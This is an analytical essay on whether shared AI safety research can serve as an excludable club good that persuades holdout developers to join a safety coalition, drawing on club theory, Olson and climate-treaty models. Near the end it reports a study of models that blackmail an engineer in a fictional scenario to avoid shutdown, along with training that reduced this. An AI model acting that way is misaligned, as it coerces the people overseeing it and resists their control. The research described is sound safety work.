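# Why shared AI safety research makes a weak club good

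## What a club good is, and why a safety coalition would want one

A club good is something that members of a group can use without leaving less for one another, and that the group can withhold from non-members. The term comes from public economics, where it describes goods between private goods, such as food, and public goods, such as national defence, which reach everyone.

Club goods are relevant to AI because developers could make AI development safer by forming a safety coalition, a group whose members accept shared safety obligations. Members might agree to test each model before release and delay it if the tests go badly, which takes time and money. A holdout, a developer that could join but hasn't, avoids that delay and expense and may progress faster than the members. The coalition therefore needs to offer developers a reason to join. One candidate is pooled research, which is safety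 research that members fund, carry out or exchange together.

### Four kinds of good

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, as with a loaf of bread. It is excludable if the provider can withhold it from people who have not paid or joined, as a cinema turns away anyone without a ticket. The two properties together give four kinds of good. The table's examples come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

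| | Excludable | Not excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivalrous** | Private good: a cross-border oil reserve | Common good: ocean fish stocks |
| **Not rivalrous** | Club good: satellite networks, academic journals | Public good: a stable climate, the eradication of a disease |

Academic journals don't quite fit the definition of a club good. A publisher can restrict an article to subscribers, but it has much less control over the finding once subscribers have read it and started to talk. Most real goods are mixed in this way. Instead of sorting goods into categories, the economist James Buchanan, in the chapter *Which Goods Should Be Public*, placed them on two continuous scales, one for how indivisible the benefit is and one for how many people share it. For safety research, too, it is useful to ask how closely it fits the definition of a club good.

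### Buchanan's clubs

Buchanan brought club goods into economics with a 1965 article, "An Economic Theory of Clubs". The standard example is a swimming pool whose members split the cost, so each new member lowers the bill for the rest (Essential Scholars, 2023). If a pool costs $12,000 a year, ten members pay $1,200 each, and an eleventh saves each of them about $109. A hundred members pay $120 each, and one more saves each of them about $1.19. But each new member also makes the pool more crowded. The club has reached its best size when the saving from one more member just equals the nuisance of the added crowding. Because a bigger pool holds more people comfortably, the best number of members and the best pool size depend on each other, and Buchanan solved for both together.

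Unlike a pool, research doesn't get crowded as more members use it. When a tenth laboratory runs a test for dangerous behaviour, the other nine can still run it just as well. Crowding therefore doesn't limit membership, and the cost per member keeps falling as the club grows. Competition can have an effect similar to crowding, because if a safety technique also makes a product more reliable, each new member that gets it reduces the others' commercial advantage. Still, a research club has little need to protect its members from crowding, so it excludes outsiders mainly to give them a reason to join.

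Marciano's history of the idea, *James Buchanan* (2021), quotes Buchanan's remark that a theory of clubs is a theory of "optimal exclusion" as well as of inclusion. It also quotes his warning that people will hesitate to share costs if "they think that exclusion will not be fully possible", since they can then hope to benefit without contributing. Buchanan was fairly relaxed about this danger because he thought that flexible enough property law could make exclusion possible in almost any case, and he counted lighthouses and vaccines among the goods that clubs could handle. Safety research is a hard test of that confidence because much of it consists of ideas, and people who have understood an idea can use it or share it after they leave the club.

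### Olson's selective incentives

In the same year, the economist Mancur Olson examined how individuals decide whether to join a group. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) argued, against the common assumption, that a large group with a shared interest will not necessarily act on it, even if every member is rational and would gain. A later dictionary entry, *collective action* (Olson, 2008), gives the example of a farmer whose crop would sell for more under a tariff. If the farm lobby wins the tariff, the farmer gets the higher price even without paying dues, and one farmer's dues will almost certainly not decide whether the lobby wins. The farmer therefore doesn't pay, and neither do the others, because they face the same choice.

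Olson argued that large groups that organise rely on selective incentives, which are punishments for those who do not contribute or rewards that only contributors receive. He said the reward has to be worth more to a member than their share of the cost, or they do better by staying out.

Olson's main example of a reward, technical journals, is close to shared safety research. The American Medical Association was a powerful lobby, but Olson thought doctors joined largely for other reasons, among them its journals. In a Michigan survey he cites, 89 per cent of doctors received the association's *Journal*, while fewer than 30 per cent read any medical literature besides that and the state society journals. University teachers, by contrast, got their scholarly journals from learned societies with no tie to their political association, which stayed weak. Olson also listed technical research among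 the services that trade associations use to attract member firms.

The medical case is only partial evidence that a coalition can attract members by offering knowledge, because the journals came bundled with other services. The association and its local societies also helped members defend malpractice suits, and Olson quotes the political scientist Oliver Garceau, who called this the one formal service that a doctor could scarcely do without. Doctors outside the local society paid more for malpractice insurance and could find it hard to get a hospital post. A doctor could not get these services second-hand, and Olson's evidence does not separate their appeal from that of the journals.

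A second reason for care in applying Olson to AI is that his strongest conclusion concerns large groups, and only a small number of companies train the most capable models. He thought that members of a small group, where each can see what the others do, may or may not bargain their way to the common good without any special reward, and that his theory could not predict which. Two of his observations about small groups apply directly to a safety coalition. The party with the most at stake tends to carry a disproportionate share of the burden, while smaller parties benefit while contributing little. And if the arrangement needs every party to sign, each one can hold out for a bribe, which may leave the whole group with nothing. A reward for members is therefore less necessary among a few AI developers than among a million farmers, but it is still useful because it gives a holdout a reason to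 join that does not depend on the outcome of the bargaining.

### The safety outcome and the safety knowledge

"AI safety" can mean two different things here, and the club argument works for only one of them.

The safety outcome, a lower chance of catastrophe, is a public good in the full sense. If the coalition's work makes a disaster less likely, the holdout's staff and shareholders are safer too, and no membership rule can change that.

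Safety knowledge is what developers use to bring the outcome about. It comes in three main kinds:

- Techniques are methods of training, restricting or supervising a model that make harmful behaviour less likely.
- Evaluations are tests of what a model is able to do and how it tends to behave, for instance whether it will help a user to build a weapon.
- Interpretability tools are methods and software for examining a model's internal computations in order to find out why it produces the outputs it does.

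A developer can keep any of these to itself, at least for a while. Blomquist and colleagues similarly observe that a safe world may benefit everyone, while the particular tools that produce it are excludable.

Confusing the knowledge that safety research produces with the safer world it helps create leads to mistakes in both directions. Someone who hears that AI safety is a public good may conclude that a safety club is impossible, when members could share an evaluation suite that nobody else has. The designer of a members-only research programme may count the safer world among the benefits of joining, but that gives a holdout little reason to join, because it mostly gets that benefit either way. Joining would, however, reduce the risk from the holdout's own models. For a leading developer that risk could be a large part of the total, but the company bears only a fraction of the harm its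 models might do to the world, so it will tend to give the reduction too little weight. Any other incentive to join has to be something the holdout would otherwise go without, and knowledge is the only product of safety research that a club can withhold.

### Where the idea of pooling came from

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave an early and careful case for shared research among AI developers. All three were then at OpenAI. They started from the worry that companies in a race will each cut back on safety to move faster, and will all end up with riskier systems than any of them wanted. They set this out as a game between two companies. Each can cooperate, which means developing responsibly, or defect. Write *a* for a company's payoff when both cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it defects against a cooperator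 and *d* when both defect. If it puts the probability that the other will cooperate at *p*, it does best to cooperate when

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*.

Raising *a* or *b*, or lowering *c* or *d*, makes cooperation more attractive. In the situations they consider, so does raising *p*, which means more trust.

Joint research was one of four strategies Askell and colleagues proposed. They suggested work on the formal verification of AI systems (mathematical proof that a system has some property), common benchmarks, shared datasets for safety research, and defences against the misuse of synthetic media. Companies working together would learn what the others were doing and come to trust each other more, and solutions to safety problems would let a company give up less by being careful. They said the work had to comply with antitrust law and must not create security problems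 for the participants, and admitted that research ideas and code are often hard to separate from a company's product plans.

They did not propose withholding the results from non-participants. Rewards for good conduct appear under a different strategy, where the example closest to a club benefit is early access to the newest computing power, a private good that is easy to withhold. Their inequality can show the effect of using the research itself as the reward. Suppose the research is worth *R* to any company that has it. If only cooperators get it, *R* is added to *a* and *b*, and the left side rises by *R*. If everyone gets it, *R* is added to all four payoffs and cancels. An exception is a published method that makes careful development cheaper. It saves money only for companies that develop carefully, so it favours cooperation even when everyone can read it. But it does this by reducing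 the cost of the obligations, and a company can use the method without joining a coalition.

The report from Carnegie and Oxford Martin, published six years later, examined what would follow if governments treated AI safety as a global public good, as several international statements had begun to do. Its sixteen co-authors, who do not all endorse every point, recommend no particular policy. They include the familiar argument that markets will supply too little safety, because a company pays for its safety work and everyone else shares the benefit. They also consider how different global public goods come about, including weakest-link goods, whose level depends on whoever does least.

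Blomquist and colleagues expect that companies can use intellectual property to restrict advances in interpretability or robustness for a time, but that the knowledge will eventually influence practice across the field, where open preprints and open-source code have been normal. They don't estimate how long this would take. They also warn that companies may invest less in safety advances if everyone expects them to share the results. A research club may therefore need to exclude outsiders to get its research funded, but may not be able to exclude them for long.

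### The inducement argument and the objection to it

The strongest case for a research club is that pooling expensive safety research, much of which developers duplicate when they work alone, can give each member far more than it contributes. Sharing the research with one more member costs almost nothing, unlike paying another cash subsidy, and each new member brings research of its own, so the offer improves as the coalition grows. The shared research also directly serves the coalition's purpose, since a developer that joins for the evaluations will presumably run them. The medical association's journals, by contrast, helped its lobbying only indirectly, by bringing in members and money. Developers already exchange some safety work through the Frontier Model Forum, today's main industry pool, so the coalition would have something to build on.

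The objection to using pooled safety research as a club good is Buchanan's own warning about incomplete exclusion. A holdout compares the pool with what it can get without joining, from published papers, open code and people it hires away from members. If most of the pooled research reaches it soon by those routes, membership adds little beyond the obligations, and by Olson's rule the reward is too small. The coalition could hold its results more tightly, but then it would be keeping safety methods from the developers whose models worry it most.

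## How to work out whether pooled research would win over a holdout

The people who design a coalition can put rough numbers on the comparison that a holdout makes before it decides whether to join.

### The participation test

A holdout that acts in its own interest joins if

exclusive value + other member-only benefits > cost of the obligations.

The exclusive value is what the pooled research is worth to the developer as a member, minus what it would be worth to the same developer as an outsider. The other benefits are whatever else the coalition gives only to members, such as cheap computing power. The cost of the obligations includes the tests, the staff and the delayed releases, but only where they go beyond what the developer would do anyway. Joining therefore costs less for a company that already tests its models because its customers insist. All three amounts should cover the same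 period, such as a year.

The exclusive value depends on four quantities:

- *V* is the full value of the research to this developer if it gets everything at once.
- *g* is the leakage share, the fraction of that value that eventually reaches outsiders.
- *L* is the leakage lag, the time between members getting a result and outsiders being able to use it.
- *h* is the time in which a result loses half its usefulness, as models change and better methods appear.

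Suppose that the benefit a result yields each month halves every *h* months. After *L* months the monthly benefit has fallen to 2^(−*L*/*h*) of its starting level. Because the decline goes on at the same rate, everything the result will yield from then on is also 2^(−*L*/*h*) of what it would have yielded from the start. An outsider that gets the result at that point has missed the rest. Since only the fraction *g* ever gets out, the outsider receives *V* × *g* × 2^(−*L*/*h*). Subtracting this from the member's *V* gives

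exclusive value = *V* × (1 − *g* × 2^(−*L*/*h*)).

The exclusive value is the whole of *V* if nothing leaks (*g* = 0), as with a perfect club good, and zero if everything leaks immediately. If results leak immediately but incompletely, members keep *V* × (1 − *g*), which outsiders never get. Some of this is likely to be tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice or from colleagues and find hard to write down.

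### An illustrative example

These invented figures show how the formula behaves. A year's pooled research is worth $100 million to a holdout, 90 per cent of that value eventually leaks, a result loses half its usefulness in 12 months, and the obligations cost the holdout $50 million. There are no other member-only benefits.

With a six-month lag, the exclusive value is 100 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.707), or about $36 million. The holdout stays out, although the research is worth twice what the obligations cost. With a one-month lag, the exclusive value drops to about $15 million. For the holdout to break even by joining, the coalition would have to keep its results from outsiders for about 10 months.

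The lag matters in proportion to how fast results go stale. The table gives the exclusive value, in millions of dollars, for three speeds.

| Leakage lag | Half its usefulness lost in 6 months | In 12 months | In 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20 | 15 | 13 |
| 3 months | 36 | 24 | 17 |
| 6 months | 55 | 36 | 24 |
| 12 months | 78 | 55 | 36 |
| Lag needed to break even | 5 months | 10 months | 20 months |

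Fast progress therefore helps a research club, because a head start of a few months covers more of a result's useful life. But it may also lower *V* if the results become obsolete before anyone has used them much.

The break-even lag is *h* × log₂(*gV* / (*V* + *B* − *C*)), where *B* is the value of the other member-only benefits and *C* is the cost of the obligations. If the coalition in the example adds $20 million of computing power, the lag it needs falls from about 10 months to a little over 4. With $40 million it needs no lag, because the $10 million of research value that never leaks covers the rest of the obligations' cost. If *V* + *B* is less than *C*, no amount of secrecy will bring the holdout in.

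One easy mistake with real figures is to use an average lag. Suppose half of the pool's value leaks at once and the other half after two years. The average lag is one year, which gives $55 million in the formula, enough to win the holdout over. Calculating the two halves separately gives about $44 million, which is not enough. The formula has to be applied to each kind of result with its own lag before the values are added up.

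*V* is what the research is worth to one particular company, so it is also a mistake to set it at what the research cost the coalition or what it is worth to the world. *V* can't be more than it would cost the company to produce equally good results itself, including what it would lose by waiting for them. A developer with a large safety team can reproduce more of the work, so its *V* will tend to be lower than that of a developer with a small team.

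### Tying a climate treaty to research

Economists first modelled this inducement for climate treaties. A country that stays out of a treaty still benefits from the members' emissions cuts, just as a holdout benefits from the safer world. Carraro and Siniscalco (1995), in *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, proposed tying the treaty to an agreement on shared research, so that a country that refused to cut its emissions would lose access to the research. Economists call making one agreement's benefits depend on joining another "issue linkage".

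Whether linkage works depends on two properties defined in *International Environmental Agreements* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1997). An agreement is profitable if every member does better than it would with no agreement. It is stable if no member would gain by leaving while the others stay, and no outsider would gain by joining. Climate agreements are often profitable but not stable. In the 1995 model, the research agreement is both, and linking the climate agreement to it makes the climate agreement stable.

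The result depends on the strong assumption that no research leaks to outsiders. El-Sayed and Rubio (2013), in *Sharing R&D Investments in Cleaner Technologies to Mitigate Climate Change*, describe the version that Carraro and Siniscalco published as a book chapter in 1997. Each country has one firm, all the firms sell in a single world market, and a firm's research lowers both its emissions and its production costs. Members share research only with one another. This is the *g* = 0 case in the participation test, where shared research gives countries the strongest incentive to be members. Carraro and Siniscalco gave a numerical example in which every country joins and none wants to leave.

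Even with no leakage, members of a research club gain partly by producing more cheaply than outsiders, and this advantage shrinks as more countries join. Carraro and Siniscalco point out that a member's payoff can therefore rise and then fall as the club grows, so that members would do best to turn some willing applicants away. Companies in a club could be tempted to do the same. That would be a serious fault in a safety coalition, which is meant to bring as many developers as possible under its obligations.

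Linkage can also shrink the research club. Carraro and Marchiori (2003), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, asked when countries would vote to link two agreements. They proved that when linkage enlarges the climate coalition, the linked coalition is no larger than the one that would form around the research alone. A country that would rather not cut emissions stays in the linked agreement only if the research more than makes up for the cuts. Such a country would have joined the research agreement anyway, but some others that would have joined it will stay out of the linked agreement because the research doesn't make up for the cuts. Countries vote for linkage only if they gain more from wider emissions cuts than they lose from a smaller research club.

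AI developers face the same choice when they already exchange safety research with few conditions. If they make the exchange depend on new obligations, some participants may leave, which would make the pool less valuable to those who remain.

### What happens when the research leaks

Rubio (2015), in *Sharing R&D Investments in Breakthrough Technologies to Control Climate Change*, replaced the assumption of zero leakage with a number, γ, that runs from 0 for a club good to 1 for a public good. The agreement in this model covers only research, and each country sets its own energy production.

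The model has *N* identical countries. A country that uses *q* units of energy gains *aq* − *q*²/2 and emits (1 − *y*)*q*, where *y* is the research it can draw on. At *y* = 1 it has a breakthrough technology and emits nothing. Each unit of emissions does harm *d* to every country, and doing *x* units of research costs a country *cx*²/2. Members of the agreement can use all of one another's research and a fraction γ of outsiders' research. An outsider can use all of its own research and a fraction γ of everyone else's. Countries first decide whether to join, then how much research to do, which members decide jointly, and finally how much energy to produce.

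Rubio proved that an agreement of all *N* countries develops the clean technology and is stable under these conditions:

- Leakage is no higher than a limit that depends on the number of countries and lies between 0.5 and 0.71. For ten countries it is 0.68.
- The harm *d* is large enough that, if one country left, the rest would still develop the clean technology.
- The harm is also large enough that the country that left would do at least as much research on its own as it did as a member.
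- The harm is below *a*/2, which ensures that more research means lower emissions.

The proof also requires 2*c* < *a*², so that research is not too expensive relative to the value of energy. Under these conditions a country doesn't gain by leaving, because it loses full access to the others' research and must either do more itself to stay clean or return to a polluting technology and suffer the harm. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Rubio expects the result to hold at higher leakage as long as γ stays below 1.

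The numerical example has ten countries and leakage of 0.05. Payoffs are in the model's own units.

| Harm per unit of emissions | Members of the stable agreement | Gain if all ten cooperate | Payoff as one of ten members | Payoff to a country that leaves the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 6 | 0.2% | 49.90 | 49.93 |
| 0.107 | 10 | 23.2% | 49.90 | 49.01 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 58.8% | 49.90 | 47.77 |

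The proof guarantees a stable agreement among all ten countries for harm between about 0.139 and 5. Harm in the middle row is below that range, yet the agreement is still stable. A country that left would cut its research from 0.100 to 0.077, but the saving would not make up for the extra pollution and the lost energy. In the bottom row, a country that left would have to raise its research to 0.179 and would still face more pollution and have less energy.

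In this model, some leakage helps because the levels of harm needed for a stable agreement fall as γ rises. Leakage makes research more productive, since one country's work also reduces emissions elsewhere that harm everyone, so the clean technology becomes worth developing at a lower level of harm. A country that leaves the agreement also has more reason to keep doing research, so it saves less by leaving.

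This effect doesn't help much with AI companies. It works between countries because each one suffers directly from emissions abroad, so it values research that reduces its neighbours' emissions. An AI company would have to care about accidents at its rivals in the same way, but it bears only part of the harm from those accidents.

The leakage in Rubio's example is also very low. The formula's nearest equivalent to γ is *g* × 2^(−*L*/*h*), the fraction of the value that outsiders get. In the invented AI example, with a six-month lag, that fraction is 0.64. To lower it to 0.05, the coalition would have to keep its results private for about 50 months.

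An earlier model by El-Sayed and Rubio gives a much less hopeful result. It has the same kind of leakage, but in the cases they solved, research reduces emissions without eliminating them. With ten countries, the stable agreement has six members if leakage is no more than 0.05, five if it is up to 0.24, four if it is up to 0.48, and three above that. No level of leakage allows more than six members, however many countries there are.

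The models differ in how much work each member must do as the coalition grows. In the 2015 model the research has a fixed target, and once the members have reached it, each newcomer reduces everyone's share of the work. In the earlier model each member does more as the coalition grows, because it takes account of the benefit to all the others. In one example with leakage of 0.25, each of ten members would do 2.0 units of research, while an outsider does 0.065, so a member could avoid a great deal of work by leaving. A safety coalition's shared research may resemble the first case, since more members can split the cost of one evaluation suite. Its obligations are closer to the second, because delaying a release is just as much of a burden on a company when ten others have signed, unless those others are competitors that now have to wait as well.

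El-Sayed and Rubio also considered an agreement under which members share their research but each decides for itself how much to do. Every country joins, whatever the level of leakage, but the agreement achieves less than 19 per cent of the gains from full cooperation with ten countries, and less than 2 per cent with a hundred.

### When the research is a public good

*Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (Barrett, 2006) considers the opposite extreme from zero leakage, where the new technology is a pure public good. It looks at two treaties, one to pay for research that anyone can then use, and one to get countries to adopt the result. *Can a Focus on Breakthrough Technologies Improve the Performance of International Environmental Agreements?* (Hoel and de Zeeuw, 2009) explains that paying for the research need not be the hard part. If the technology needs a fixed amount of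 research and promises enough benefit, each country may pay its share because the project would fail without it. Adoption is harder when it costs a country more than that country gains, because each waits for the others, and having the research gives nobody a reason to join. Barrett concluded that such treaties generally do no better than treaties to cut emissions. Many countries may join, but only when the treaty doesn't leave them much better off.

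Barrett allowed one exception, which Hoel and de Zeeuw (2010) describe as a technology with network externalities, meaning that each adopter gains more as others adopt it. A common format for safety tests could work like this if regulators and customers came to expect it.

Hoel and de Zeeuw found another exception to Barrett's result by assuming that further research lowers the cost of adoption. With enough research, adopting becomes worthwhile for each country on its own. A large, stable coalition is then possible in some cases, because its members can choose a better level of research than countries acting separately would. But if that much research is too expensive for countries to fund without a coalition, Barrett's result holds and the stable coalition achieves very little. A published safety method that makes careful development cheaper would likewise spread good practice without bringing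 anyone into the coalition.

### The simulated offer to the United States

The models above mostly assume identical countries. Buchner, Carraro and colleagues (2002), in *Back to Kyoto?*, applied issue linkage to a real holdout. The United States withdrew in March 2001 from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding emissions targets for industrialised countries. Buchner and colleagues simulated an offer by the European Union, Japan and the former Soviet Union to cooperate with the United States on research if it met its Kyoto target, and to cooperate without it if it refused.

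Buchner and colleagues used a six-region model of the world economy and climate, in which research raises output and lowers emissions per unit of output. The three regions making the offer were already committed to their targets. China and the rest of the world stayed outside both agreements. The researchers left out international trading of emission permits to give the research offer its best chance, because trading makes the targets cheaper to meet and reduces the need for new technology.

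In the model, some knowledge reaches every region, and a parameter, β, sets the extra share of the world's knowledge that only members of the research agreement receive. A higher β means more exclusive research, which is the opposite of leakage. The six values tested range from 0.10 to 1.50. Since β can exceed 1, it is not a percentage, and there is no simple way to convert it into a leakage share.

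They put the offer through three main tests, for the period to 2010 and again for the period to 2050:

1. Profitability: does every region do better with the linked agreement than in the existing situation, in which the United States is out and nobody pools research?
2. Stability: once the agreement exists, does any region gain by leaving it?
3. Credibility: if the United States refuses, would the other three really do better by shutting it out than by sharing research with it anyway?

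The table gives the results for each value of β. The first two answer columns are for the United States and are the same for both periods.

| β | US gains from the linked agreement | US prefers staying in to being shut out | Other three all prefer to shut it out, to 2010 | Same, to 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | No | No | No | No |
| 0.20 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.33 | No | Yes | No | No |
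| 0.66 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1.00 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 1.50 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The other three regions gained from the linked agreement at every value of β. The United States gained only when β was 0.66 or higher. At 0.66, its welfare to 2010, measured by discounted consumption, rose from 12.113 to 12.123, or less than 0.1 per cent. The threshold could be anywhere between 0.33 and 0.66, since no values in between were tested.

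Buchner and colleagues give two reasons why the United States was the hardest to satisfy. It was the only one of the four that would have to start paying for emissions cuts. It also did a great deal of research, so it supplied much of what the others would gain from the pool. The same would be true of a leading AI developer asked to join a coalition of companies with weaker safety teams.

Stability was easier to achieve. At a β of 0.20 or higher, the United States did better inside the agreement than shut out of it, and the other regions had no reason to leave at any value tested. This threshold is lower than 0.66 because the stability test compares membership with being outside a working research club, and in these simulations the United States did worse there than with no club. At 0.33, it would rather join than be shut out, but it would most prefer no club. The participation test at the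 head of this section also compares joining with staying out while the pool goes ahead, so it gives the right answer only if the members are willing to run the pool without the holdout.

The three regions' willingness to carry out the threat failed over the period to 2050, because there was no value of β at which all three did better by shutting the United States out. At a β of 0.66, the European Union's welfare was 27.93 if it carried out the threat and 27.98 if it kept sharing research with a country that ignored its target. The three regions gained more from American research than from American emissions cuts, so they had good reason to give in. In the shorter period, the threat was credible at 0.20 and 0.66 but not at 0.33 or 1.00. Because the result switches back and forth as β rises, even the favourable cases are weak support for the threat. It is harder to say whether AI developers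 would carry out such a threat, because they would be withholding safety methods.

Buchner and colleagues then tried dropping the emissions targets and keeping only the research cooperation, as Barrett had proposed in 2001. Countries were willing to join, and the agreement was profitable and stable from a β of 0.20. But global emissions were about 13 per cent higher in 2010, and 48 to 49 per cent higher in 2050, than when the three regions met their targets without sharing research. Most of the gap in 2050 came from dropping the targets, but the research also raised output faster than it made production cleaner. When every region in the world joined, emissions were still about 10 per cent higher in 2050. A research pool without obligations could go wrong similarly if its techniques helped developers increase models' capabilities faster than their safety.

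Buchner and colleagues present their figures as a guide to mechanisms rather than as forecasts, and say other models should test them. Results from other simulations are mixed. Rubio lists three that found research cooperation can increase membership and two that were more pessimistic.

### From countries to companies

A company, like a country, will weigh what it gets inside the club against what it gets outside, and a threat to exclude it will work only if it expects the members to follow through. Other assumptions need more care when applied to companies.

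In most of these models, an agreement binds its members once they sign, and they share everything it covers. In practice, a company could join, take the research, put little effort into its obligations and keep its best results to itself. The coalition would then have to pay for monitoring, which would make membership more expensive.

The models also treat leakage as fixed. Among companies it will probably grow with the coalition, since each new member adds people who know the results and may later work elsewhere. A pool that looks attractive with three members may be less attractive with eight, because outsiders may learn the results sooner.

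Instead of joining a coalition or staying alone, a holdout may be able to form a rival coalition with other holdouts. The standard treaty model allows only one agreement, but Carraro and Siniscalco reviewed models that let outsiders form their own and found that several coalitions usually emerge. Two or three AI developers that disliked a coalition's rules could pool their own safety research on easier terms. The value of that rival pool would then be part of what they get by staying out.

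The largest difference is that companies compete for the same customers. In the simulation of the Kyoto offer, knowledge that reaches another region helps that region without taking sales from the one that produced it. A company that joins a safety pool has to give its results to rivals, so it gives up part of its commercial lead, especially if the results reveal how its models work.

The participation test can include this loss. Let *D* be the harm to the company if rivals get its results at once instead of never. Its results would have leaked in time even if it had stayed out, so joining costs it only the head start. If its results leak in the same way as the pool's, that cost is *D* × (1 − *g* × 2^(−*L*/*h*)). Subtracting it from the exclusive value leaves

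(*V* − *D*) × (1 − *g* × 2^(−*L*/*h*)).

Leakage thus reduces both what the company gains from the others' results and what it loses by sharing its own. The net effect still works against joining. If *D* is $30 million in the invented example, a six-month lag leaves the holdout with about $25 million instead of $36 million, and the lag needed to break even rises from about 10 months to about 20. A developer far ahead in safety research may have a *D* as large as its *V*. Research would then give it no reason to join at any lag, and the coalition would have to offer it something else.

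## Which safety findings get out, by what routes and how fast

The coalition's designers must estimate a leakage share and a leakage lag for each kind of result before the research exists, because the participation test requires both. Outsiders can get a safety result in seven ways. The developer may publish it or release the code. Someone who knows it may change employers. Outsiders may infer it from a public model's behavior or train their own model on that model's outputs. A law may force the developer to disclose it. Outsiders may also discover it independently.

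### Estimating the share and the lag for one result

A result rarely gets out all at once. A new training method, for example, consists of an idea, a recipe detailed enough to follow, the code and data, and the know-how of the people who made it work. We can estimate how much of the result's value reaches outsiders by dividing that value among the parts, finding the route by which each part will get out first, and discounting each part for how long it takes to get out. The invented figures below are for a method that loses half its usefulness in 12 months.

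| Part of the method | Share of the value | First route out | Lag | What outsiders get, as a share of the full value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 30% | Conference talk | 2 months | 27% |
| Recipe | 40% | Published paper | 6 months | 28% |
| Code and data | 20% | Outsiders rebuild them | 12 months | 10% |
| Know-how | 10% | None | Never | 0% |

The leakage share is 90 per cent, because only the know-how stays inside. Allowing for the delays, outsiders get 65 per cent of the full value, which leaves members an advantage worth 35 per cent.

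A paper or a legal filing usually has a planned date. Staff departures and independent rediscoveries happen by chance, so it is easier to estimate how often they happen than when. Suppose a rival would take 20 months on average to hire someone who knows the method, and 30 months on average to discover it independently. If the monthly chance of each stays constant, the two rates add up (1/20 + 1/30 = 1/12), and the rival would learn the method by one route or the other after 12 months on average.

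Outsiders get more from an uncertain wait than from a fixed lag of the same average length, because an early leak gains them more than an equally late one loses them. They can expect a fraction *r* / (*r* + 0.693/*h*) of a result's value, where *r* is the combined monthly rate at which it gets out and *h* is the number of months in which it loses half its usefulness. Here the average wait and *h* are both 12 months, so outsiders can expect 59 per cent of the value, compared with 50 per cent for a fixed lag of 12 months.

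### How fast technology leaks in other industries

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic study of how quickly companies' technical information reaches their rivals, using data from 100 American firms. Rivals knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, on average, and generally knew in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked within about a year.

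If safety research leaked at that speed, a research club would be just about viable. In the previous section's invented example, the coalition had to keep its results from outsiders for about 10 months to win over the holdout.

Lags are longer when measured to the point where outsiders use a finding rather than the point where they learn of it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to follow scientific findings through the American economy. The most common lag between one firm's science and another firm's citation of it was 3.3 years, compared with 4.8 years for technology at the same companies. A citation appears only after the second firm has done its own work and written it up, so outsiders could have used the finding well before then. AI researchers also post papers online without waiting for a journal, so lags of several years are a poor guide to their field.

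### Publication

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic described in December 2022, shows how far a published training method can spread. The developer writes a set of principles, the model criticises and revises its own answers using them, and further training rewards the answers that fit them best. This replaces much of the human labelling that a developer would otherwise pay for.

Google researchers were working with written principles within a year. In October, Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues (2023) presented *ConstitutionMaker*, a tool that turns a user's feedback on a chatbot into principles and adds them to the chatbot's instructions, without any training. In December, the company's technical report *Gemini* (2023) described a recipe for safety training data "loosely inspired" by constitutional AI. Google used variants of its own content policy as the constitution and had a language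 model revise answers and choose between candidates.

Chinese developers later used the method too. Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), published in July, cites Anthropic's paper and describes a dataset of principles to follow and to avoid. Alibaba had language models write answers that kept to the principles and answers that broke them, and used both in training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) came out that December, two years after Anthropic's paper. DeepSeek used the method to reward answers that software cannot check automatically, with the model's own votes as the feedback, and reported much better results on subjective evaluations. Anthropic had presented the method as a way to make models harmless, but it became a general way to improve them, so its value to an outsider was partly commercial.

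By 2026 people outside Anthropic were reusing the text of its principles as well as the method. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.7 to translate Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into separately scored criteria, and lets the user adjust the weight of each one. *Thomson* (2026), a report on building "sovereign" models that follow public rather than company principles, keeps the constitutional approach but replaces the commercial constitutions with one written by an open project.

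Deliberative alignment spread faster, although OpenAI held part of it back. OpenAI introduced the method, which trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers, in December 2024. *STAR-1*, an outside version from April 2025, criticized earlier studies for not supplying concrete policies or datasets. Its researchers therefore wrote their own policies for eight categories of harm, drawing on usage rules published by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and built a training set of about a thousand examples. Withholding the data had gained OpenAI about four months before someone produced a working substitute, though not necessarily an equally good one.

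Companies still publish methods of this kind. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) explains how Anthropic reduced "agentic misalignment", in which a model acting on its own in a fictional dilemma does something like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values brought the rate down to about 3 per cent. A set of conversations in which the AI advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as a set of temptation examples 28 times its size, and did better on a broader test of alignment.

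Kutasov and colleagues listed the six steps that produce the advice conversations, and tested the effect of omitting some. If Claude doesn't rewrite the final answer to fit its constitution, the rate of misbehaviour is 19 times as high. Such details save outsiders a good deal of trial and error, and they include dead ends, which companies have little commercial reason to share. But Kutasov and colleagues warn that undocumented details may matter when other organisations try the method, or that those organisations' models may respond differently.

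The post also gives a rare measure of how long a developer had a method to itself. Anthropic had applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, so it had them for more than five months before publishing them.

Google DeepMind has made such delays a policy for some of its work. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had tightened internal review and put a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the Financial Times that the company had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The embargo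 was not aimed at safety research, but members of a safety pool would want findings like these.

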